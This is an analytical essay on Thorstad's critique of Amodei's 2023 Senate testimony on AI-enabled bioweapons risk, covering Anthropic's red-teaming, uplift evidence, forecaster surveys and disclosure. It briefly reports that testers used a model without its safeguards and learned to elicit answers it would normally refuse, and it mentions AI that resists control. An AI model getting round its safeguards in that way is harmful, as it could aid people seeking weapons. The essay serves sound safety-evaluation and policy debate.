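# David Thorstad's objection to Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony on AI and biological attacks

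## What Amodei told the Senate and what he offered in support

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a subcommittee of the US Senate that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the claim lacked public evidence. Their dispute is about AI and biology, but also about how far anyone should believe a warning when most of the evidence for it is private.

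Amodei left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and in 2021 founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic's main product, Claude, is a large language model (LLM), like ChatGPT. LLMs are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in language. Thorstad writes the blog Reflective Altruism. A February 2025 podcast episode, Bio(un)ethical's *#18 David Thorstad*, introduced him as an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University and an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute. His blog series "Exaggerating the risks" argues that a catastrophe that ends or cripples humanity is much less likely than many people who worry about it believe. By the end of 2023 the series had turned to biology, and Thorstad (2023) challenged the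 views of the philosopher Toby Ord in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*.

### The hearing

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023 before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also testified. Four days earlier, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal wanted to go further. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), his aim for the session was to "write real laws, enforceable laws."

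Amodei filed a written statement, read a shorter one under oath and then took questions. The versions differ slightly, in some ways that matter.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks were bias, invasions of privacy, misinformation and copyright infringement, which were already present or soon would be. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, as AI systems became good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own and resist control. Amodei spoke of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, only when discussing long-term risks.

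Amodei's biological claim was about a "large-scale biological attack", not extinction, and he never said how many deaths would make an attack large-scale. Blumenthal at one point asked about superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus on its own, which combined the medium-term and long-term risks. Amodei separated them in his reply, saying that the biological risks were likely in two to three years and that the risks from truly autonomous models were further off, though perhaps not by much.

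### The claim, step by step

Amodei's argument about biology takes up one paragraph of the written testimony. It has four steps.

1. Some steps in using biology to do harm require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks.
2. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".
3. A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggests a "substantial risk" that AI will fill in all the missing pieces.
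4. This could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

Amodei explained the first two steps more fully about two weeks later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said he was worried about pieces of knowledge that are scattered across many textbooks or appear in none of them, not about a chatbot repeating alarming facts about smallpox that anyone can look up. Some of these pieces are what specialists call tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. He said the models mostly could not supply these pieces yet. Sometimes they could, but even then they sometimes made things up, which Amodei described as the thing "keeping us safe".

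Amodei's case depends mostly on the third step, which he supported with a general argument about the pace of AI. He proposed roughly measuring the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 32 times over two years at the slow end and 8,000 times over three years at the fast end.

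These large numbers measure what goes into a model. The testimony contains no figures for how much of the missing biology the model could then supply. A reader could accept everything Amodei said about chips and algorithms and still not know whether a model 32 times more powerful would fill in half of the missing steps or all of them. To judge that, the reader would need to know how performance on the biological tasks had been changing, and had to rely on Anthropic's unpublished study for that information.

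The fourth step also depends on the assumption that a lack of knowledge is a large part of what holds would-be attackers back. In his spoken statement, Amodei called the knowledge gap "one of the things" that keeps us safe. This allows for other barriers, such as materials, equipment and practical skill, but he did not say how much protection they would give once the knowledge gap had closed.

Amodei's claim was a forecast about risk and capability. He said there was a substantial risk that AI would become able to help with a biological attack, and that this could widen the pool of people capable of one. He did not predict that anyone would carry out an attack, or say that AI would certainly be able to help. On the podcast he would not put the chance at 100%, and said "It could be 50-50." He was less careful earlier in the same interview, when he said the trend showed "every sign" of a real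 problem in two or three years. His spoken testimony was also blunter than the written one. It described AI "enabling many more actors to carry out" attacks, while the written version mentioned only a wider range of actors with the technical capability. Still, the hedged reading is the fair one, because it matches what he wrote and what he said when the interviewer pressed him.

The written forecast is also conditional, describing a substantial risk "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Amodei left this clause out of his opening statement at the hearing, so the forecast he gave there was unconditional. He brought the condition back near the end, when Hawley asked each witness for recommendations. He said that without something in place to restrain what AI systems can do, "we're going to have a really bad time."

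The condition makes the forecast harder to check. The forecast could still be right if a year passed without an attack, since the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried. Amodei also did not say which guardrails would count as appropriate. He warned that bad actors could build their own AI, steal it, or adapt a powerful model that someone else had released openly, so protecting Anthropic's own models would not be enough. Researchers can still check whether a model with its safeguards off can give people the knowledge they lack.

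Two to three years after the hearing is July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei was slightly less exact in his answer to Hawley, saying he would "really target 2025, 2026" and allowing some chance of 2024. Blumenthal had already given a shorter estimate in his opening remarks, saying that a number of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away.

### What Anthropic disclosed about the evidence

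Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had spent six months on an intensive study with "world-class biosecurity experts", and that he would describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail". He offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He said Anthropic had already briefed a number of government officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results disquieting. The offer of a briefing had some value for senators, but everyone else was left with thin support, since neither the results nor the names of the people alarmed by them were public.

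The day after the hearing, Anthropic published a longer account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming means testing a system by having people try to get harmful results from it. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing Anthropic's model for harmful biological information. They used a private version without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protect the public one, and they learned how to get it to answer questions it would normally refuse. The results therefore concern a model with much of its protection removed, which fits the condition in the testimony.

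The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not in all. They found "indications" that larger models were more capable. Anthropic also found that changes in training and automatic filters made harmful answers harder to get, and it had added both to its public model.

Anthropic concluded from this that an LLM without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be out of reach. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already have, usually the internet. The company judged the effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". But the same post listed, as future research, an experiment to measure how much an LLM speeds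 up harmful work compared with a search engine. Nobody had yet measured uplift, so the statement about it, which is the one that matters most for the forecast, was a judgement by people who had seen the model's answers.

Anthropic did not name its outside experts in the post. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (November 2023) reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm, for the 150 hours of testing. Anthropic declined to tell Semafor anything more about the findings.

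Gryphon gave the fullest public account of the testing more than four months after the hearing, in Casagrande (2023), *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, which was addressed to a Senate forum on AI. Casagrande's staff wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge along the route to a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least sometimes, and a few critical ones right nearly always.

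Gryphon and the developers then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to compare the current models with versions that simulated those of several months or a year before. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a year earlier his team would probably have judged the risk low, and that a year later models that could truly aid misuse might already be on the market.

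This is the best public support for Amodei's third step, since it concerns biology directly and shows change over time. But Casagrande did not say how large the improvement was, so outsiders could not reconstruct the trend Amodei was extrapolating. Correct answers to an expert's questions also do not show that a model can help a novice. Casagrande wrote that the red teaming alone could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether an LLM was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. He called the lack of a sufficiently large comparison a major shortcoming of the work so far.

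At the end of 2023, outsiders knew roughly how the testers had worked and the general direction of the results. Anthropic had not published the questions, the models' scores and error rates, or the scores of the older versions. It called the details of its findings "highly sensitive", which can explain why it withheld them. But there was also no adequate comparison group of people attempting the same work with only the internet, because nobody had yet gathered that evidence on the scale required.

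### What Amodei wanted Congress to do

Amodei used the forecast to argue for laws, and he made three requests. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the finished models on company servers, so that the United States would keep its lead and bad actors would not get the technology. The second was to require new models to pass safety tests during development and again before release. Outside testers and government security experts would take part, and misuse of biology would be among the first things they tested for. The third was to fund the science of measurement through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a proposed national research facility for AI. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened fast.

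In his written testimony, Amodei accepted that rigorous testing standards might lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. He also worried about companies releasing powerful models openly, because they can then no longer monitor how the models are used or cut off anyone's access. He told the subcommittee that the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks, but he thought this path was dangerous.

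Because Amodei's forecast supported such large requests, it drew attention from people who opposed them. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that thought such regulation premature, quoted his testimony among the warnings that accompanied calls for a federal AI agency. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026, a month before the three years in his forecast were up, Amodei and Anthropic were again asking Congress to make testing compulsory. This time they also wanted independent evaluators to review the results and fines tied to a company's global revenue.

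## Thorstad's objection that the claim lacked public evidence

The argument below combines Thorstad's complaint about the missing public evidence with the method he uses in other posts. It is a reconstruction, and the wording of its steps is not his.

### How Thorstad argues about risk

"Exaggerating the risks" is aimed mainly at effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them rank existential risk among the world's most important problems. According to Thorstad, leading effective altruists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%, which he considers too high. He had found it hard to get them to tell him exactly what the threat was, so he first spent three posts collecting about a dozen reasons why policymakers and experts in biosecurity and public health doubt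 that the risk is so high. He then asked whether the arguments for the high estimates were strong enough to overcome those doubts.

One example is his post on Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30. Thorstad searched the chapter for evidence supporting that figure. Ord lists pathogens that have escaped from laboratories, and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu. Thorstad replied that nobody thinks pandemics on that scale carry a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe. Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme and its 9,000 scientists, and Thorstad complained that Ord left out how far they fell short of a useful weapon. Thorstad further objected that "questions are not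 arguments", in response to Ord's question about what will happen once the technology is within reach of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with nerve agents in the 1990s.

Thorstad ended with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but he did not say he had proved Ord wrong. When Ord suggested that states might develop such a pathogen as a deterrent, Thorstad allowed that this could be true and objected only that one sentence was not enough to establish it.

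The method works only if experts are as doubtful as Thorstad says. One reader objected that he had called most experts deeply sceptical based on a group of researchers at King's College, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other team. That is weak evidence of a consensus, and Thorstad would probably not have accepted so little from Ord.

### The objection to Amodei, step by step

Applied to the testimony, the method gives roughly this argument:

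1. An extraordinary claim made to lawmakers needs evidence that other people can inspect.
2. What Anthropic published was not evidence of that kind.
3. A forecast by extrapolation needs a measured trend in the thing it forecasts.
4. People without access to the private results therefore should not have believed the claim, or acted on it, at the strength with which Amodei stated it.

Thorstad's argument shows only that outsiders could not check Amodei's claim. It does not show that Anthropic had no evidence either, which is implausible after months of expert testing. Even if Thorstad was entirely right about the public evidence in 2023, Amodei could still have been right that AI would acquire the capability by 2026.

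### How extraordinary the claim was

Amodei's claim was much less extraordinary than Ord's. Ord estimated the probability of a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, while Amodei spoke of a substantial risk that more people would become able to carry out a large-scale attack.

One of Thorstad's own examples shows how far a large-scale attack can fall short of an existential risk. He points out that a thousand-page report commissioned by the US government, on research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, never mentioned existential risk. The largest casualty figure it modelled was 80 million. This supports his case against Ord, but 80 million people are about 1% of the world's population, and anyone would call an attack that killed that many large-scale. An argument that no pathogen is likely to wipe out humanity does not show that an attack of that size,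 or one a hundred times smaller, is unlikely.

A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, made the same point about Thorstad's first three posts on biology. The commenter wrote that those posts were mostly about existential risk, and that AI could make bioterrorism easier and kill a great many people even if the existential risk stayed tiny. Amodei's later warnings were still about harm well short of extinction. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his fear that people might gain "an easy way to kill millions of people" and says that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

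Some of Thorstad's reasons for doubt do apply to Amodei's claim. He cites a 2014 study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who called it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for attacks with mass casualties. They expected any real attack to use a less than ideal pathogen and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest. However, the study came out long before ChatGPT, and Amodei was arguing that AI would change what such people could do.

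Amodei's general worry was fairly ordinary by 2023. ITIF quotes a report from that year in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, found broad agreement among experts that the new tools were "likely to pose some biosecurity risks". That is much weaker than what Amodei told the Senate. The date he gave and the word "substantial" were unusual, and he most needed evidence for those.

How much evidence a speaker should give also depends on the audience. Thorstad holds his opponents to an academic standard. On the podcast Into AI Safety, in October 2025, he said it was important to write serious papers and get them past expert reviewers at good journals. He also said that persuading people on the internet is easy, and that anyone who does so without getting them to think an issue through had "better be very, very sure" of being right. He was talking about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario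 about the future of AI, but the warning fits a Senate hearing quite well, because senators have a few minutes for questions and no way to check the answers.

Peer review is too much to ask of testimony, though. Legislators often have to act on unreviewed briefings, and half the period covered by a two-year forecast might pass before the review was finished. It is more reasonable to ask that someone independent of the company be able to examine the methods and scores. Amodei's offer of private briefings met only part of that request.

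### What outsiders could check

Thorstad's objection is close to correct, judging by what Anthropic had published by the day after the hearing. The company had shared its conclusions with the public, but not the scores or a comparison group.

1a3orn, an anonymous blogger on technology and science, reached a similar verdict later in 2023. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open LLMs, which anyone can download and run. None of them provided good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best were Anthropic's statements, which depended on the company's own reading of data that nobody outside it could see. The rest led back to a single experiment without a control group, so the number of citations made the case look much stronger than it was.

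"No public evidence" is slightly too strong if Thorstad meant it literally. A sworn statement by someone who has seen the results is some evidence, and so is the fact that outside specialists did the testing. Listeners should find the claim somewhat more likely as a result, but they can't judge how much more without knowing how large the effect was.

### Whether the forecast needed a measured trend

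A forecast with a date needs to be based on a rate of improvement. If one year's model reliably answered 20% of the critical questions and the next year's answered 40%, readers could argue about when models would reach 95% and whether progress would slow before then. If readers knew only that the newer model did better, that point could be one year away or ten. Neither Amodei nor Casagrande published such a rate for biology.

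Thorstad's critics have a reasonable reply to a stricter version of this demand, which would require proof of harm before accepting any forecast of it. Such proof would come too late to prevent the harm. In his post on Ord, Thorstad noted that experts had found little empirical support for alarm about do-it-yourself biology. A reader answered that the worry was about the biology of, say, 2085, and that nobody can have empirical support for the dangers of a year that has not happened.

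One of the research teams that 1a3orn criticised made a similar defence. It conceded that its study, which lacked a control group using Google, did not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. But it stood by its main point, which was about future models that would be more capable and invent fewer answers.

This reply answers a demand for evidence of the harm itself, but it does not excuse the lack of trend data, since Anthropic was able to measure in 2023 how quickly its models were improving and report the figures. The 2085 example also helps Amodei less than it helps Ord, because Amodei was forecasting only two to three years ahead, and current measurements should be quite informative over so short a period.

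### Whether information is what holds attackers back

Even a measured trend in what models know would not have been enough to support the claim. 1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim that LLMs make biological attacks more likely. The Substitution test is whether the information is unavailable elsewhere, such as in a search engine or a textbook. The Blocker test is whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. If the information is easy to find, or if something else is stopping the attacker, an LLM that supplies it adds little danger.

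Amodei's argument needs to pass both tests. His claim about knowledge missing from Google and textbooks would pass the Substitution test if true, but it was still untested. The test can also be too strict, because information that is technically available may be scattered and hard to recognise as important. A model that gathers it in an afternoon saves an attacker real work. Uplift is the better measure because it counts that saving.

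Amodei offered less evidence on the Blocker test, and the history in Thorstad's post on Ord counts against him. The Soviet programme had thousands of trained scientists and the resources of a state, but an expert whom Thorstad quotes judged that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Aum Shinrikyo had members with advanced skills in chemistry and biology, but it tried and failed to make a biological weapon. Both groups had access to textbooks. A defender of Amodei can answer that they may have lacked tacit knowledge, which is part of what he expected AI to supply. The disagreement then depends on whether a model can teach practical skills through text, which is a question for experiments.

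Montague, a biosecurity researcher, made a more specific argument about practical obstacles in a 2023 paper. He held that the hardest stage in developing a pandemic weapon is testing whether the pathogen would spread among people. Few analysts had looked past the earlier stages because those were so difficult. Technology is making them easier, but he argued that better access to information does little to remove the obstacle of testing. The argument is strongest for attacks meant to kill the largest numbers of people and applies less to smaller ones. His claim that information does not remove the main barriers also leaves open whether it helps with others.

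How much an AI system raises the risk by helping with one step depends on how the steps combine. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack needs four independent steps and a would-be attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of managing each. The chance of managing all four is then 1 in 10,000. An AI system that made one step certain would raise this to 1 in 1,000, a tenfold increase, even with the other three obstacles still in place. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* had something like this in mind, describing a series of steps that are all getting easier, with LLMs speeding up one of them. But if one of the remaining steps is nearly impossible for the people concerned, the risk would still be tiny after a tenfold increase, so Amodei's argument depends on the other barriers being surmountable.

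Other sceptics also considered factors besides information. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Semafor that an AI tool adapted for biology could be riskier than a general chatbot, but that the physical engineering would remain very difficult. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, replied to the testimony in *AI Biorisk*. Despite his scepticism, he counted small groups making biological weapons among the most worrying of AI's speculative risks, and asked which measures against it would work.

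Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made the most systematic version of the sceptics' case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025). They reviewed the research on two ways AI might add to biological risk: LLMs giving people information and help with planning, and specialised AI tools helping to design new biological agents. They found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and openness. The available literature suggested that the AI of the time posed no immediate risk. They wanted researchers to analyse every step from an idea to actual harm, because a good score on one step is weak evidence about the others.

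Their review supports Thorstad on the state of the public evidence well over a year after the testimony, but it does not refute Amodei. The paper first appeared in December 2024, before his two to three years had passed, and Peppin and colleagues said more work was needed to understand how future models could raise the risk. One of the authors, Nick Frosst, co-founded Cohere, which sells LLMs, so the sceptical side had commercial interests too.

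### Believing the claim and acting on it

Thorstad's conclusion is more convincing about what to believe than about what to do. Someone who had seen only the public material in 2023 had good reason to take the warning seriously but little reason to accept its predicted date.

Whether the evidence justified action is harder to judge because Amodei asked for several measures, some more burdensome than others. Funding the science of measurement makes sense even if the evidence is poor, since its purpose is to produce better evidence. Compulsory testing of new models is more burdensome, but it would also have produced some of the data that the sceptics found missing. The objection is strongest against restrictions on open models, which would heavily burden people who had done nothing wrong, based on results they could not see.

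The discussion around *Propaganda or Science* includes the argument that if open AI models sped up the cure for several kinds of cancer, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. This comparison holds only if future attacks resemble those of 2001, and Amodei warned that they might be much larger. But a legislator deciding whether to restrict open models would have needed some estimate of how much larger and how likely they might be, and in 2023 Amodei had not given one in public.

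## The defence from private tests, dangerous details and precaution

By the end of 2023, people who worry about AI and biology had already given most of the possible answers to Thorstad's objection, usually while explaining their own work or arguing with other sceptics.

### Evidence that few people could see

The simplest answer is that Anthropic had evidence the public lacked, from six months of expert testing whose results worried the officials it briefed. Amodei also pointed out that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns with senators in March 2023. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm did the testing, told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science.

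Lawmakers also often act on secret information, as a commenter who works at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, pointed out in reply to 1a3orn's criticism of the evidence. The commenter's example was laws on spying and nuclear secrets, which often rest on what intelligence agencies know. Another commenter gave the counterexample of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which did not exist. The comparison is also weak because intelligence agencies answer to congressional committees that can demand to see their files, whereas Anthropic chose whom to brief and then told the public how they had reacted.

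That reaction is hard to weigh without the test results. Suppose a senator thought there was a 20% chance that AI would be able to fill in the missing steps by 2026. Suppose also that a briefing would disquiet officials 90% of the time if this was true and 60% of the time if it was false, since watching a chatbot discuss weapons would disquiet many officials even if its answers were of little practical use. On these made-up figures, learning that officials were disquieted should raise the senator's estimate to about 27%. The test scores could have changed it much more, in either direction.

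In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn listed some of what outsiders would have needed to know: the size of the effect that Anthropic called small, whether it would still be there if the attacker had textbooks and academic journals as well as the internet, and whether the experts had spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online.

Anthropic also had an interest in the rules it proposed. Large companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones, and restrictions on open models would hurt competitors that release their models for free. Amodei may still have been sincere, since he accepted that the rules might slow AI development, including Anthropic's, and few businesses would invent a danger in their own product. But he could have misjudged the evidence, and Anthropic should expect people to ask for its data when it has a stake in the outcome.

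### Dangerous details

Anthropic had a reason for its secrecy. A list of the questions that a chatbot answers well on the way to a biological weapon would be a clear example of what biosecurity specialists call an "information hazard", which is true information whose publication could help someone do harm. The SecureBio commenter argued that the behaviour of scientists in this field makes more sense once one knows that they often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share. This could also innocently explain why Thorstad had trouble getting anyone to tell him exactly what the threat was. The commenter admitted that the secrecy is bad for everyone's judgement, since a person who has misread a secret example is still wrong and outsiders can't correct the mistake.

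However, the danger lies in the content of the answers, and much of what the sceptics wanted could be disclosed without revealing that content. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic published the design and overall scores but withheld the plans, which showed that it could report on such tests without releasing the dangerous details.

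It could not have published all of this in July 2023, because it had not yet run a comparison of that kind. But Anthropic wrote at the time that it had developed "quantitative evaluations" of what its models could do, so it had some numbers. A responsible disclosure in 2023 could have given:

- the number of questions, and how the experts marked the answers
- the share of answers that were right, wrong or invented, for older and newer models
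- the name of the outside firm that did the testing
- confirmation of the scores by a government laboratory or another body cleared to see the questions

Amodei could also have told the senators that the comparison with the internet was still missing. Someone on 1a3orn's side of the argument went further, telling the SecureBio commenter that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information should invite trusted people who disagree with it to work on the research, and pay them.

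Publishing one overall score for biology would have added little risk. It would have given a would-be attacker some idea of how useful the model might be, but Amodei had already done that in an open hearing. Anthropic had good reason to withhold scores for each step, which would be more dangerous because they could show an attacker where a model helps most.

### Acting before proof

The argument from precaution is that lawmakers cannot wait for proof, because the proof might be an attack. Amodei told the senators to "skate to where the puck is going" and make policy for the AI that would exist in two or three years. In 2026 he connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot tell what a technology will do until it is too late to manage the effects easily. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to itself in May 2025, when it adopted the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3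 because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training to develop biological weapons.

This is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is, since the same argument works whether the chance is 1% or 30%. A measure is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A cheap measure can therefore be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely, but an expensive one needs better evidence.

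Screening DNA orders is one of the cheaper measures, as is the funding for measurement that Amodei requested. Laboratories buy DNA made to order, and the companies that sell it can check both the customer and the sequence. These checks help against any attacker, whether or not the attacker uses AI. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that most of what people should do to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. In early 2026 the United States still had no law requiring the checks. Amodei now supports such a law, but his written testimony in 2023 did not ask for one.

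### Whether past attacks are a guide

History suggests a low number, since no biological attack by an individual or small group has killed more than the five people who died in 2001. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics that spread unnoticed, addressed this difficulty in his own field in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023). "Out-of-distribution" is a statistical term for cases unlike those a person or model has learned from.

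Kaufman argued that causing a catastrophic pandemic takes less and less knowledge, talent and money, partly because of AI, and that this makes a different kind of attacker relevant. Terrorists use fear as a political tool, but a few people believe that the world would be better off without humans. They would have no interest in a small attack, which would cause suffering without bringing them closer to their goal, so their absence from the record of past attacks is little evidence of what they would do if they could kill everyone.

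The second part of this argument is about extinction, and it needs the kind of support that Thorstad found missing in Ord. The first part also applies to Amodei's more modest claim. If very few people have ever been able to carry out a large-scale attack, the small number of attacks may reflect a lack of ability rather than desire.

One reply is that the number of capable people has already grown a great deal. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Amodei answers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because someone who can finish a doctorate in molecular biology is usually disciplined and has a career to lose. AI could give the same ability to people who would never have got through the training.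 If he is right, the good behaviour of biologists is poor evidence about everyone else. But his argument assumes that AI can replace the training, and he and the sceptics disagree about that.

A commenter on Kaufman's essay objected that a biodefence researcher, or someone close to one, probably carried out the 2001 attacks, and that it seemed wrong to worry more about amateurs with chatbots than about experts with good laboratories. Kaufman agreed that the experts were the greater danger at the time, but he expected this to change as biology became easier for everyone else. Kaufman, whose job is to prevent such attacks, also accepted that readers who distrust experts who won't share their full reasons should be much more sceptical than he was, which is close to Thorstad's position.

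Kaufman gives good reasons not to treat the historical death toll as an upper limit, but he does not offer an alternative figure.

### What forecasters expected

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The wording appears to include laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

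The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The generalists gave similar answers.

If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected deaths would be 0.003 × 100,000 = 300 a year without the new capability and 0.015 × 100,000 = 1,500 a year with it. The true figures would be higher, since 100,000 was the minimum. Over ten years at the higher rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the lower rate.

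The experts also thought that safeguards would reduce the risk. In another scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against attempts to get round the safeguards, and if the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Expected deaths would fall from 1,250 a year to 400. Luca Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, the safeguards would be worth about $7 billion a year. This figure covers the whole package, including the restriction on open models, which is the part that burdens other people most.

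None of this is close to an existential risk. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one in 80,000 people worldwide. If, for illustration, one in 10,000 such epidemics caused an existential catastrophe, then even with a 1.5% chance of such an epidemic each year, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 1 in 9,000, some 300 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. A reader could therefore accept every figure in the survey, agree with Thorstad about existential risk, and still want the safeguards.

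The survey measured experts' judgements, not uplift, and the judgements were rough. The experts gave a higher risk if AI did well on a written test (1.5%) than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus (1.25%), when one would expect the opposite. The gap is small and may be noise, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

The forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Most of them did not expect a model to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. This supports what Amodei said about the pace of progress, but its effect on the 1.5% figure is less clear. An expert who learned how early a model had matched the virologists might become more worried, or might decide that the test was less meaningful than it had seemed.

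Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, limited his estimate to individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. His model combines the number of people at different levels of education, the share who could make such a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would spread, and the number of deaths if it did. He then assumed that AI had raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it could also help plan an attack. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed his work and gave their own figures.

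| Estimate | Yearly chance without the AI capability | Yearly chance with it | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | 300 to 1,500 (at the minimum of 100,000) |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 to 14,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 to 8,000 |

Righetti's probabilities are lower because he left out states, larger groups and accidents. His death tolls are higher because he expected a typical epidemic of this kind to kill about 2.5 million people. The risk grows five to seven times in all three rows, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Righetti used data from a forecasting survey, and the Institute helped him run the survey of his reviewers.

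Righetti's ranges are very wide. With the AI capability, his 90% range for the yearly chance runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate without AI. Much depends on how many capable people would try, and there is hardly any data on this. He assumed fewer than one in a million a year, and if the true rate were ten times lower, the risk would be too. The figures are good enough to show that moderate safeguards are probably worth their cost, but not to say with confidence how large the risk is.

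### How Amodei restated the case in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei feared that an LLM could guide a person of average ability through the whole process of making and releasing a biological weapon over weeks or months, helping whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps someone with a computer. He had previously described the danger mainly as models supplying missing knowledge. He now wrote that models were approaching the knowledge needed for the whole process, or might already have it. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested to him that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

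Some sceptics had said in 2023 that everything was on Google. Amodei replied that this was never true, and that by the end of that year LLMs were "clearly" giving information that Google did not for some steps. His reply again depended on evidence that outsiders could not check.

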